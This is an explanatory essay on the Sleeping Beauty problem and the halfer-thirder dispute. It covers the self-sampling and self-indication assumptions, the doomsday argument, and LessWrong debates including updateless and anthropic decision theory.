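# Sleeping Beauty and anthropic reasoning debates on LessWrong, 2009 to 2024

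## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and what do halfers and thirders disagree about?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and memory. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole plan in advance. Every waking feels the same to her, and nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

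A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/2, while thirders hold that it should be 1/3. Their dispute is a simple case of anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists, or is awake, as an observer. It remains unsettled even though the arithmetic takes only a few lines. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, estimated that about a hundred articles had been written on the problem by 2017, and posters on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning well, argued over the same two answers in long threads.

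The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised examples like the Sleeping Beauty problem in unpublished work. Robert Stalnaker learned of them there and gave the problem its name. Zuboff was interested in personal identity. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) argued that on the ordinary view of persons one's own existence would be an incredible coincidence, and took the fact that one does exist as evidence against that view. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the puzzle as an example in a study of forgetful decision-makers, gave reasons for two different answers and left the question open. Philosophers took it up after Elga (2000) argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. David Lewis replied the next year in defence of 1/2.

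### The case for each answer

Halfers argue that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. On Sunday it is 1/2 because the coin is fair, and she is already certain that she will wake at least once, however the coin lands. Halfers conclude that waking tells her nothing new, so she has no reason to change her credence.

Thirders usually start by counting awakenings. If the experiment is run 100 times, Beauty will wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those awakenings will follow heads. So about a third of her awakenings follow heads, and she can't tell whether she is in one of them. Halfers reply that she should count tosses, half of which land heads. The frequencies don't determine whether she should count awakenings or tosses.

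Elga himself argues for 1/3 without counting wakings. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If someone tells her the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because she can't tell the two wakings apart. If someone instead tells her it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it, and she should give a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. All three possibilities get the same credence, and since their credences must add up to 1, each gets 1/3.

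This does not answer the halfer's objection that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes. Elga agreed that she doesn't, in the sense that waking rules out no way the world might be. But her own position in time is now relevant to the coin, because if it is Tuesday the coin must have landed tails. He concluded that a perfectly rational person can sometimes revise a credence with no new information and no mental mishap. Other thirders argue, persuasively in Winkler's view, that Beauty does gain information, because she learns that she is awake at this moment, when she might have been asleep, even if she doesn't know what day it is.

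A related objection is that a thirder Beauty knows on Sunday that she will give heads a probability of 1/3 on Monday, so she should adopt 1/3 at once. Winkler replies with the example of Fred, who wakes early on a winter morning without a clock. A siren will sound at seven if the schools are closing for snow, and Fred thinks the chance of that is 1/2. As the silence continues, his estimate drops because seven o'clock may already have passed, and at 6:59 it might be 1/3. Fred can predict this when he first wakes, but he would still be wrong to start at 1/3. His estimate shifts predictably because he doesn't know what time it is, even though his memory is sound.

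### Two general rules

The two answers rest on two rules meant to cover every case in which people are unsure which observer they are. Armstrong (2017) sets out both rules with their arithmetic in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, then puts the probabilities aside and asks instead what Beauty should do.

The halfer's rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Your reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among. Armstrong takes Beauty's to be all her wakings in the experiment. SSA keeps the probability of each coin result at 1/2, then divides it equally among the wakings in that world. The single heads waking gets the full 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each.

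Thirders use the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who might exist, each weighted by how likely they are to exist. This favours worlds with more observers while still accounting for how probable each world is. Each of Beauty's three possible wakings has a 1/2 chance of happening, so they get equal weight and each has a probability of 1/3.

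| | SSA (halfer) | SIA (thirder) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| It is Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

SSA doesn't specify which reference class to use, and its answer depends on the choice. Suppose the class includes Beauty's wakings and also eight bystanders who are awake elsewhere however the coin lands. Beauty's wakings then make up one of nine members after heads and two of ten after tails. Finding herself in the experiment is therefore more likely after tails, so her credence in heads falls to 5/14, or about 0.36. Adding more bystanders moves it closer to 1/3. A halfer has to explain why the bystanders should be left out. SIA gives 1/3 whichever class one chooses, provided the class includes every observer Beauty might be.

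The name SIA is used in two ways. Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, defines SIA as an addition to SSA which says that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Using the two together gives the thirder's numbers. On LessWrong, SIA means the combination, according to a footnote in the forum's entry *Self-Indication Assumption*. Armstrong also uses the name this way.

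### When Beauty learns that it is Monday

The last row of the table poses a difficulty for each side. Suppose someone tells Beauty, after she wakes, that it is Monday. She rules out tails-and-Tuesday and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For the SSA halfer, heads had 1/2 out of the remaining 3/4, so its probability becomes 2/3. For the thirder, heads had 1/3 out of the remaining 2/3, so its probability becomes 1/2.

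Armstrong describes a clash between two intuitions that nearly everybody shares. One is that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and the other is that it should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. The ordinary rule for updating on evidence does not let her keep both. Halfers keep the first, so they have to accept that her credence rises to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Thirders, who keep the second, have to accept that waking up lowers her credence to 1/3, even though she knew she would wake.

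Winkler gives a more everyday version of the problem. A new sleeping pill works for half of those who take it. The others wake once in the night, go back to sleep and don't remember it in the morning. Bob takes the pill and wakes in daylight. Thirders say his credence that the pill worked should be 1/2, which is surely what most people would say, but the SSA halfer has to say 2/3.

Lewis accepted that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. He argued that this news gives her evidence about where she stands in relation to the future, and that this evidence bears on the coin. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, objected that this undercuts the halfer's starting point. If news about her position in time can bear on the coin, then so might the news that she is now awake inside the experiment, and Lewis gave no reason for counting the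 first as relevant evidence but not the second. The objection is good, but it shows only that Lewis's argument for 1/2 is incomplete.

Both positions become harder to accept as the number of wakings grows. In Bostrom's extreme version, tails leads to a million further wakings after Monday. The thirder wakes with a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads, so she is nearly certain that a fair coin lands tails. The halfer wakes with a credence of 1/2 and, on hearing that it is Monday, becomes just as certain of heads. Bostrom turned the halfer's result into a bet. The researchers will toss a coin ten times and end the experiment only if all ten land heads; otherwise a million more wakings follow. On Monday, knowing the day, Beauty may take a bet that pays $1,000 if all ten land heads and costs her $100,000 otherwise. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, but a halfer who updates as Lewis did puts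 it above 99 percent and takes the bet.

Some halfers, called "double halfers", keep their credence in heads at 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday, which means giving up the ordinary updating rule, or at least its usual application. Bostrom's proposal is of this type. He argues that the Beauty who knows that it is Monday is a different stage of Beauty from the one who did not know, so the earlier stage's conditional credences do not automatically apply to the later one. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) counts thirders as the majority in print and argues against halfers who follow Lewis in raising their credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. The argument supposes that Beauty dreams, and can reason in her dreams, on both nights however the coin lands.

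### A coin that creates people

In the incubator variant, no one exists until a machine tosses a coin and creates either one person or two, in separate dark rooms. Bostrom's version creates two people on heads, but Armstrong's creates two on tails, to match Beauty's two awakenings on tails. In Armstrong's version, someone in one of the rooms who knows how the machine works gives heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA, as before.

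A halfer could say that Beauty had a credence of 1/2 on Sunday and never learned anything to change it. The person in the incubator's dark room had no earlier credence, so a halfer about that case has to defend SSA directly.

In the beard case, seeing a black beard plays the role that learning it is Monday plays for Beauty. The first man created has a black beard, and the second, if there is one, has a white beard. When the lights come on and the man sees that his beard is black, his credence in heads goes to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA. Bostrom used this case to argue against staying at 1/2 throughout. Before the lights came on, the man had to allow that he might see a white beard, which would have proved that the machine made two people. Seeing a black beard must therefore lower his credence in two people. The reasoning looks just as strong when Beauty learns that it is Monday, so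 it is a little odd that Bostrom later settled on 1/2 for her both before and after she learns this. His answer depends entirely on his distinction between stages of Beauty.

### Doomsday and the Presumptuous Philosopher

Two further cases made the choice of rule look urgent. Nobody runs the Sleeping Beauty experiment, and the choice could have waited if it affected only puzzles about coins and beards.

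The doomsday argument applies SSA to the human race. AlexMennen's LessWrong wiki entry *Doomsday Argument* illustrates it with round numbers. About 100 billion humans have been born so far, and the entry compares an eventual total of 200 billion with one of 100,000 billion. A human picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is the smaller one, and a 0.1 percent chance if it is the larger. Finding oneself that early therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to 1, so someone who began with even odds ends up more than 99 percent sure that about half of all humans have already been born. A halfer who learns that it is Monday updates in the same way, taking an early position as evidence that not many come after.

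SIA removes the effect completely. The larger total contains 500 times as many people one might have been, so an SIA reasoner multiplies its odds by 500 before considering birth order. Birth order then divides them by 500, which leaves the odds set by ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on. Dennis Dieks put forward an early form of SIA in 1992 for this purpose.

The same factor leads to Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment when there is nothing for it to cancel. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion, and the existing evidence does not favour either. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion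 times more likely. Nobody knows where humans come in the order of all observers, so there is no doomsday-style correction to reduce that ratio. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) presents the two cases as a dilemma, since Sleeping Beauty seems to call for SIA, but SIA leads to this absurdity.

A thirder can try to avoid that conclusion by treating extra wakings of one person differently from extra people, so that 1/3 is right for Beauty and SIA is wrong for populations. Bostrom mentions this option but doubts that it helps much, since the version with a million wakings involves only one person, and a physical theory could in principle predict how often somebody wakes. He also thinks the philosopher's case is less far-fetched than it sounds. Cosmologists do not know whether the universe is finite or infinite, and an infinite one would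 almost certainly contain infinitely many observers in exactly one's own state of mind. Anyone who extends the thirder's reasoning to these observers should already be certain that the universe is infinite, and remain certain even after two centuries of measurements to the contrary.

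## How did LessWrong posters argue for one half or one third in 2009 and 2010?

In 2009 Stuart Armstrong posted what he then regarded as a proof of SIA, a position he later retreated from. He thought SIA was essentially the only consistent way to answer the doomsday argument. His proof started from a case nobody disputes and changed one detail at a time until it reached SIA.

### Armstrong's hundred rooms

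In case A, a hundred people wake in a hundred rooms. One door is red and 99 are blue, but the colour is only on the outside, so nobody can see their own. An occupant who knows all this should be 99 percent confident that their door is blue.

Case B adds a coin toss. An hour after waking, the occupants are told that the person behind the red door will be killed if the coin lands heads, and everyone behind a blue door if it lands tails. A few minutes later, the survivors are told that the killing is over. Armstrong argued that a survivor should still be 99 percent sure of being behind a blue door, because people behind either colour had the same 50 percent chance of dying. One commenter objected that the survivor would then also be 99 percent sure that the coin landed heads. This follows from ordinary updating, since 99 of the 100 people survive if the coin lands heads and only one survives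 if it lands tails, so surviving favours heads by 99 to 1.

The remaining cases shift events earlier:

- **C:** The coin toss comes before anyone exists, though the killing still comes later.
- **D:** As in C, but the occupants learn the rules only after the killing.
- **E:** As in C, but the killing happens before anyone wakes.
- **F:** As in C, but the people who would have died never exist at all.

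Armstrong saw no reason to change the 99 percent at any step. In case F, heads produces 99 people behind blue doors and tails produces one person behind a red door, so being 99 percent sure of blue means being 99 percent sure of heads. These 99 to 1 odds match the ratio of people in the two worlds, as SIA implies. An SSA reasoner who counts only the people who exist would put heads at 50 percent.

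Some commenters rejected the step from C to D. One said that the probability of blue drops to 50 percent at D and stays there, because from then on only survivors learn about the set-up. Another said that an occupant in C divides credence among all hundred people and then updates on surviving, while an occupant in D can divide it only among survivors.

Armstrong replied by inserting two cases between them. In the first, the people about to die also hear the rules before the killing. In the second, they first hear that they are going to die. Survivors have the same experience in both cases as in D. Anyone who says 50 percent in D and 99 percent in the inserted cases therefore has to let a survivor's credence depend on what people who are now dead had heard.

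That position is awkward, but SSA permits it, since a reference class can leave out people who never learn of the experiment. A defender of SSA could also count the dead, keep the answer at 99 percent through E, and change it at F, where there are no dead to count. The argument therefore makes some reference classes harder to defend but doesn't prove SIA.

### neq1's case for one half

The main argument over Sleeping Beauty itself began in May 2010, when a poster called neq1 defended 1/2 and drew more than 350 comments. neq1 gave the usual halfer argument that Beauty learns nothing new by waking, since she learns only that the researchers have woken her at least once.

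neq1 drew this as a probability tree, whose branches give SSA's 1/2 for the heads waking and 1/4 for each tails waking. On this view, thirders go wrong by treating the three possible wakings as equally likely.

To make the thirder's method look absurd, neq1 imagined a coin with a 99 percent chance of heads, where heads leads to one waking and tails to a hundred. In a thousand runs there would be about 990 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a thirder would wake with a credence in heads of about 1/2. A committed thirder will accept this result, but neq1 thought it ridiculous that Beauty should go from 99 percent to roughly even odds because of a waking she knew was coming.

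neq1 also objected that the thirder's fraction isn't a proper probability, because the number of wakings depends on how the coin lands. A thousand tosses with 400 heads give 1,600 wakings, while 550 heads give 1,450. neq1 professed not to know what the fraction of heads wakings would converge to. It converges to 1/3. Another poster, jimrandomh, got there by dividing the expected number of heads wakings per experiment, 1/2, by the expected number of wakings, 3/2. So the fraction is perfectly well behaved, but it's still an open question whether Beauty's credence should match it.

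Vladimir Nesov raised a different problem with counting wakings. He argued that Monday and Tuesday both happen after tails, so they aren't mutually exclusive the way heads and tails are. He asked what Beauty should think when Tuesday arrives if she ruled it out on Monday. Another poster, Roko, replied that she is having only one of the experiences at any given time. Nesov's objection also applies to neq1's tree, which gives the two tails wakings separate probabilities.

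The tree also conflicts with what neq1 said about Beauty learning that it is Monday. neq1 said that if the researchers always tell her on Monday, however the coin lands, her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But updating the tree's numbers on Monday gives the SSA halfer's 2/3. neq1 avoids this by returning to the "at least once" reasoning, since Beauty was certain to hear at some point that it was Monday. neq1 therefore used two methods that agree when she wakes but disagree when she learns the day.

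### Two bets that point in opposite directions

Radford Neal had defended 1/3 with a bet that Beauty is offered at every waking. She wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If her credence in heads is 1/3, she expects to gain 2 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3, or about $0.33, and accepts. If it is 1/2, she expects to lose $0.50 and refuses. Accepting is the better policy because she loses $3 in half the experiments and wins $4 over two wakings in the other half, for an average gain of $0.50.

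neq1 agreed that she should accept, but only because tails pays twice. The bet no more reveals her credence than a threat would. If someone promises to punch you for wrongly guessing tails but not for wrongly guessing heads, you will probably guess heads, without being certain that the coin landed that way.

neq1 then devised a bet that favours 1/2. Beauty loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1 on tails. The researchers ask for her decision at every waking but count only the last one. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, she seems to expect 1 × 2/3 − 1.50 × 1/3, a gain of about $0.17, so she accepts. In fact, accepting loses her $1.50 in half the experiments and wins her $1 in the other half, an average loss of $0.25.

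But that calculation leaves out Beauty's knowledge that her decision doesn't count if it is Monday and the coin landed tails. A thirder gives each of the three wakings a probability of 1/3, with payoffs of −$1.50, nothing and $1, so she expects to lose about $0.17 per waking. There are 1.5 wakings per experiment on average, which gives the loss of $0.25. She refuses the bet, as a halfer does. A halfer who remembers that tails pays twice will also accept Neal's bet, as a thirder does. Halfers and thirders who take the rules into account therefore make the same choice on each bet.

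Roko followed Wei Dai's view that probabilities are for making decisions, and concluded that the best probability for Beauty to use depends on how she is paid. If she collects her winnings at each waking and spends them on a chocolate bar, she does best to assign tails a probability of 2/3. If she gets a single payment after the experiment, she does best with 1/2. Roko thought the choice between them was just a debate about words.

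The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He thought a bet that Beauty can win, collect and spend on the spot was much more directly connected to what state she is in than one whose payment depends on other situations. Another poster, timtyler, pointed out that the researchers ask for her credence "now". neq1 replied that "now" means one bet, so tails shouldn't count twice. Hanson gives a decent reason to measure credence with Neal's bet, but a halfer can still say that the question is about the coin, not which waking this is.

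### Symbols, mornings and a notebook

Within days, Joanna Morningstar (2010) defended 1/3 in *Conditioning on Observers*, objecting that the halfer's credence in heads stays at 1/2 however many wakings follow each result, but must jump to zero if heads leads to none. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because under neq1's rule the credence falls smoothly to zero as the chance of waking after heads shrinks. For example, if Beauty has a 1 percent chance of waking after heads and is certain to wake after tails, her credence in heads on waking is 1/101.

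In a comment on the post, AlephNeil gave a better argument for 1/3. Before the experiment, someone randomly assigns the symbols alpha and beta to Monday and Tuesday, without telling Beauty which is which. Each time she wakes, she sees the symbol for that day. Suppose she sees alpha. If the coin landed heads, there was a 1/2 chance that her only waking would fall on the alpha day. If it landed tails, she was certain to wake on that day. Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1), which is 1/3. Seeing beta gives the same answer. Surely a meaningless symbol makes no difference, so she should also say 1/3 without it.

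The example uses neq1's own reasoning against neq1. If it matters only whether something has happened to Beauty at least once, then she now knows that she has woken at least once on the alpha day, which is twice as likely after tails. A halfer can reply that she learns that *this* waking has an alpha on it, which has a chance of 1/2 after heads or tails. But then Beauty can no longer describe her evidence simply as having woken at least once. AlephNeil was also wary of the argument, because he had come to suspect that probability is ambiguous in such cases and that a halfer could produce an equally rigorous argument.

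AlephNeil also described a sleeper who wakes in the evening one day a week and in the morning on the other six. For a minute after waking, the sleeper can't remember which day it is, and so should give morning a probability of 6/7. In a second version, a coin toss each week decides whether the sleeper wakes on the one evening or the six mornings, and the sleeper hibernates for the rest of the week. In the long run, 6/7 of wakings are still in the morning, but neq1 gave morning a probability of 1/2.

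AlephNeil asked what would happen if someone tossed the coins for two weeks in advance. There is a 1/4 chance of two evening wakings, a 1/2 chance of six mornings and one evening, and a 1/4 chance of twelve mornings. By neq1's method, the probability of morning is now 1/2 × 6/7 + 1/4 × 1 = 19/28, or about 68 percent. Why should it matter when the coins are tossed? neq1 replied that knowing you are on a two-week path is different information from knowing you are on a one-week path. This reply is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on where one experiment ends and the next begins, even if the sleeper's life is the same.

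Halfers also had persuasive examples. neq1 imagined a population in which half the people have a cancer without symptoms. Researchers wake the healthy people once and the sick people nine times, with amnesia between awakenings. If they all reason like thirders, each will say they are 90 percent sure they have cancer, although only half do. The commenter cupholder replied that 90 percent of those statements come from people with cancer. The sleepers are therefore well calibrated if one counts statements, but not if one counts people.

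This prompted cousin_it to reformulate the puzzle without amnesia. Someone tosses a hidden coin and asks you to name a number, then writes your answer in a notebook, once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. The best number depends on how you care about the notebook. The example shows that double counting alone can make 1/3 the best answer. A thirder can object that it leaves out the second waking, in which Beauty is present and has to think about the coin again.

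### How the votes fell

Phil Goetz, who favored 1/3, found the discussion depressing. He thought people who had studied probability for years were doing "worse than random" on a small, simple problem with a definite answer. The votes don't support that claim, at least if 1/3 is correct.

A poster called Jack ran a poll in the comments on Morningstar's post, and readers upvoted the comment they agreed with. The comment for "one-third" has a score of 20, and the one for "one-half" has 3. On a second question, the comment calling the problem unambiguous has 14, and the one saying it can reasonably yield either answer has 11. Because downvotes can lower these scores, they don't show how many people held each view.

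The poster mattnewport complained of vote-rigging after voting for one third and finding its score at zero. Others suggested a withdrawn vote or a software fault. Elsewhere on the site at the time, a commenter gave the split as 12 to 4. A few dishonest votes wouldn't explain the large lead for one third, but they could easily have changed the result on ambiguity.

Professional philosophers also lean towards one third, though many more of them are undecided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, breaks down the answers to a survey run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. Of the 429 philosophers who answered the Sleeping Beauty question, 28 percent favoured one third and 19 percent one half, while 40 percent were agnostic or undecided. Another 8 percent thought the question too unclear to answer, and 3 percent said there was no fact of the matter. There were only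 13 decision theorists in a sample from a narrower group of departments, of whom seven chose one third and one chose one half.

### Does the payoff settle it?

Late in 2010 a poster called ata argued that the dispute disappears once somebody says how Beauty's answers will be rewarded. ata compared it to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is around. People can agree about the vibrations in the air and still argue because they mean different things by "sound". Long-run frequencies and the best betting odds are usually the same, so nobody has to say which they mean by "probability", but the two can differ when the same judgement may count more than once.

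Suppose Beauty guesses heads or tails at each waking and gets a dollar every time she is right. Always guessing tails earns her $1 on average and always guessing heads earns $0.50, so she should guess tails. If only Monday's guess counts, the choice makes no difference.

ata also considered a logarithmic score, which penalises Beauty more heavily the less probability she gave to what actually happened. If both tails answers count, saying 1/2 costs her an average of 1.5 bits and saying 1/3 costs about 1.38, so 1/3 is better. If only one tails answer counts, 1/2 costs 1 bit and 1/3 costs about 1.08, so 1/2 is better. This is cousin_it's notebook with numbers in it.

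ata thought the usual rules of probability gave 1/2, but that Beauty would do better to ask the researchers why they wanted to know. A belief has to make some difference to what she should do or what she should expect to see, and the original question specifies neither.

One commenter objected that payoffs can be just as ambiguous as probabilities. For example, "Beauty gets a dollar if she is right" leaves open whether she can get it twice. The commenter added that one can make the probability question precise without mentioning money, by asking for the probability of heads given at least one interview that week or given an interview today. ata replied that the claim was only that some ambiguous questions about probability are really clearer questions about payoffs. Another commenter cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought betting was too vulgar a basis for probability.

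samshap, in *samshap's shortform*, later noted that several LessWrong posters seemed unsatisfied with ata's answer, which was understandable given the forum's commitment to working out what one should believe. Their dissatisfaction seems reasonable. Fixing the payoff tells Beauty what to do, but a thirder and a halfer who both understand Neal's bet will accept it and still disagree about the coin. ata's argument only removes that disagreement if there is nothing more to a credence than its use in bets and predictions.

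Chris Leong admired ata's post, but replied in a later one that most people have no bet in mind when they ask for a probability. Leong thought each side had a reason for using "probability" the way it does. Halfers want to measure something objective about the coin, so they treat the second waking as a distortion to correct, as if a malicious experimenter had recorded every tails twice. Thirders want to know what Beauty should expect from her own position, and she can't correct for a waking she doesn't remember.

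Some thirders might say that the halfer's objective probability is meaningless, because Beauty can't observe the double counting. Leong answered with an example about rulers. Beauty measures an object, then forgets everything except the number she got. She then measures an object twice as tall, using a ruler whose marks are twice as far apart, and gets the same number. She can't tell that the heights differ, but an outside observer can. Leong concluded that both uses of "probability" are legitimate and that choosing between them is a matter of convention.

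A halfer in the comments thought Leong had the two sides reversed, and that the halfer's probability looks like the more subjective one. In the commenter's example, Alex sleeps in the same room and wakes on only one of the two days, chosen at random. If he finds Beauty awake, his credence in heads should fall to 1/3, because she was certain to be awake after tails but had only a 1/2 chance of being awake after heads. A halfer Beauty stays at 1/2, because she expects to find Alex awake half the time however the coin landed. The two can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Leong replied that they are answering different questions.

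Another commenter said that Beauty and Alex should both answer 1/3, since finding each other awake rules out the case where the coin landed heads and Alex wakes on Tuesday, leaving three equally likely cases. The halfer pointed out that the same reasoning gives Beauty 1/3 if she finds Alex asleep, so she would have to say 1/3 before she looked. AlephNeil had used the same reasoning to argue for 1/3, with alpha and beta in place of Alex awake and Alex asleep.

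## Can a theory of decision replace the disputed probability?

ata wanted Beauty to ask how her answers would be rewarded before she worried about her credence. Wei Dai had already gone further in 2009 with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which Beauty never makes the disputed update and still knows what to do.

Someone using UDT compares whole policies, such as "accept this bet whenever I wake". For each policy, she works out what would happen in every possible world if all her copies followed it. She weights each result by that world's initial probability, then picks the policy with the best total. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* describes the essence of UDT as giving up conditioning on observations. According to *another attempt to explain udt*, until Beauty learns whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she can act as if there were no fact of the matter.

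Dai tried this on the Presumptuous Philosopher, who uses SIA to declare the theory with more observers almost certainly true. In Dai's version, skipping the physicists' experiment saves a dollar, but if the theory with fewer observers is true, a power plant later built on the wrong physics explodes and kills a person. Under UDT both theories keep their starting probability of 1/2. But the larger world has about a trillion times as many copies of the decision-maker, so skipping the experiment saves about a trillion dollars there and causes one death in the smaller world.

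The question is now whether a trillion tiny savings can outweigh a death. Someone who thinks the savings can outweigh it will skip the experiment, as a believer in SIA would, and someone who thinks they can't will run it. Dai concluded that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. He was unsure whether to adjust his ethics to fit his intuitions about probability or do the reverse, and allowed that perhaps the two shouldn't be linked so closely.

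He had worked through similar arithmetic in an earlier post to a mailing list. Suppose the experiment costs each copy $1, and wrongly skipping it costs more, but only in the small world. You can reason as all your copies at once, giving each world a probability of 1/2, or as a single copy who doesn't know which world she is in. The two methods recommend the same choice only if the single copy gives the small world a probability of

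L₁ ÷ (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ is how bad it is for one copy to lose $1, and L₂ is how bad it is for a trillion copies to lose $1 each. If L₂ is a trillion times L₁, the probability is one in a trillion and one, as SIA requires. If L₂ is no worse than L₁, the probability is 1/2. Dai suspected that most people put L₂ far below a trillion times L₁, and that this is why the philosopher doesn't seem to deserve a Nobel Prize. On this account the probability is itself a value judgement, which Dai found somewhat unsatisfactory.

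Puzzles like Sleeping Beauty led Wei Dai to updateless decision theory (UDT). His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* puts Sleeping Beauty first and the usual test cases for decision theories, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, last. He had been thinking about such questions since 1997, when he wondered how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

### Yudkowsky's green rooms

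Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, found a different reason to distrust anthropic updates. In his 2009 dilemma, an experimenter makes twenty copies of you. If a coin lands heads, 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room, so you update to 90 percent confidence in heads.

The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. The deal goes ahead if they all say yes. You care about all your copies equally. After heads, the deal gains them $12 in total (18 × $1 − 2 × $3), and after tails it loses them $52 (2 × $1 − 18 × $3). If you are in a green room and assign heads a 90 percent probability, you expect a gain of $5.60 (0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52), so you say yes. But before the experiment, you would expect a policy of saying yes in a green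 room to lose $20 (0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52).

The disagreement between halfers and thirders doesn't explain this. Twenty people exist however the coin lands, so SIA gives 90 percent, and so does SSA if its reference class includes everyone in the rooms.

Yudkowsky took the conflict to show that anyone who could rewrite how they make decisions would stop updating on anthropic evidence. But he was uneasy about throwing out anthropic reasoning, because he thought he would then have to conclude that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms briefly by chance out of disordered matter.

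The commenter Psy-Kosh then restated the problem without copying. Twenty ordinary people meet and agree on a strategy. A coin flip determines whether they draw from a bucket with 18 green marbles and 2 red or one with 2 green and 18 red. Each person takes a marble and looks at it privately. The experimenter offers everyone with a green marble the same deal as before, and the numbers are the same. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point, since anyone holding a green marble clearly should be 90 percent sure that it came from the mostly green bucket. Any objection the dilemma raises to anthropic updating therefore applies equally to ordinary updating. The mistake seems more likely to lie in the step from belief to decision.

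Bostrom suggested a repair to that step in conversation with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had also given a version in which the copies care only about paperclips. Saying yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. Beforehand, the bet loses one paperclip on average, but a copy who is 90 percent confident of heads expects to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 paperclips.

Bostrom suggested that people who make a decision together should share responsibility for it. After heads there are 18 people in green rooms, so each is responsible for 1/18 of the result. After tails there are two, so each is responsible for half. Heads then gets a weight of 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.05, and tails gets 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. The equal weights cancel the update, and the bet comes out at 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, so everyone refuses. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". Bostrom's method gives the right answer, but it is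 odd to update on being in a green room and then divide by exactly the number that undoes the update.

### What Beauty should pay for a ticket

Armstrong presented anthropic decision theory (ADT), a version of UDT for anthropic problems, on LessWrong in 2011 and revised it in 2017. ADT uses only what halfers and thirders both accept: the coin is fair, identical copies will choose alike, and ordinary decision theory works in ordinary cases. Armstrong thinks people who argue about Beauty's bets usually forget to say how much she cares about her other wakings.

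He relies on three principles. First, Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a later choice, provided the later Beauty remembers the commitment and wants the same things. Second, how a situation came about doesn't matter, so people the incubator has just created should choose as an original Beauty would have planned for them. Third, two situations call for the same choice if they have the same set-up and every joint decision the copies could make gives each person the same results in both. He needs the third principle only for selfish Beauties. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT), who chooses the act with the best causal effects, could object to it because one copy's choice doesn't cause another's.

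Suppose someone offers Beauty a ticket at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she is a total utilitarian, she adds up the gains of all her wakings. Buying at a price of *x* loses *x* after heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails, because she buys twice. She breaks even when

(1/2) × 2(1 − *x*) = (1/2) × *x*

so she pays up to 2/3 of a pound. An average utilitarian treats the two tails wakings as different people and averages their gains, which gives (1/2) × (1 − *x*) = (1/2) × *x* and a top price of 1/2. One bets like a thirder and the other like a halfer, though neither has used an anthropic probability.

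Deciding whom an agent cares about raises the same problem as choosing SSA's reference class. Suppose the average utilitarian also cares about the eight bystanders who earlier lowered the halfer's credence in heads to 5/14. The gain on tails is now averaged over ten people and the loss on heads over nine, so her top price rises to 9/14. This equals SSA's credence in tails when the reference class includes the same bystanders.

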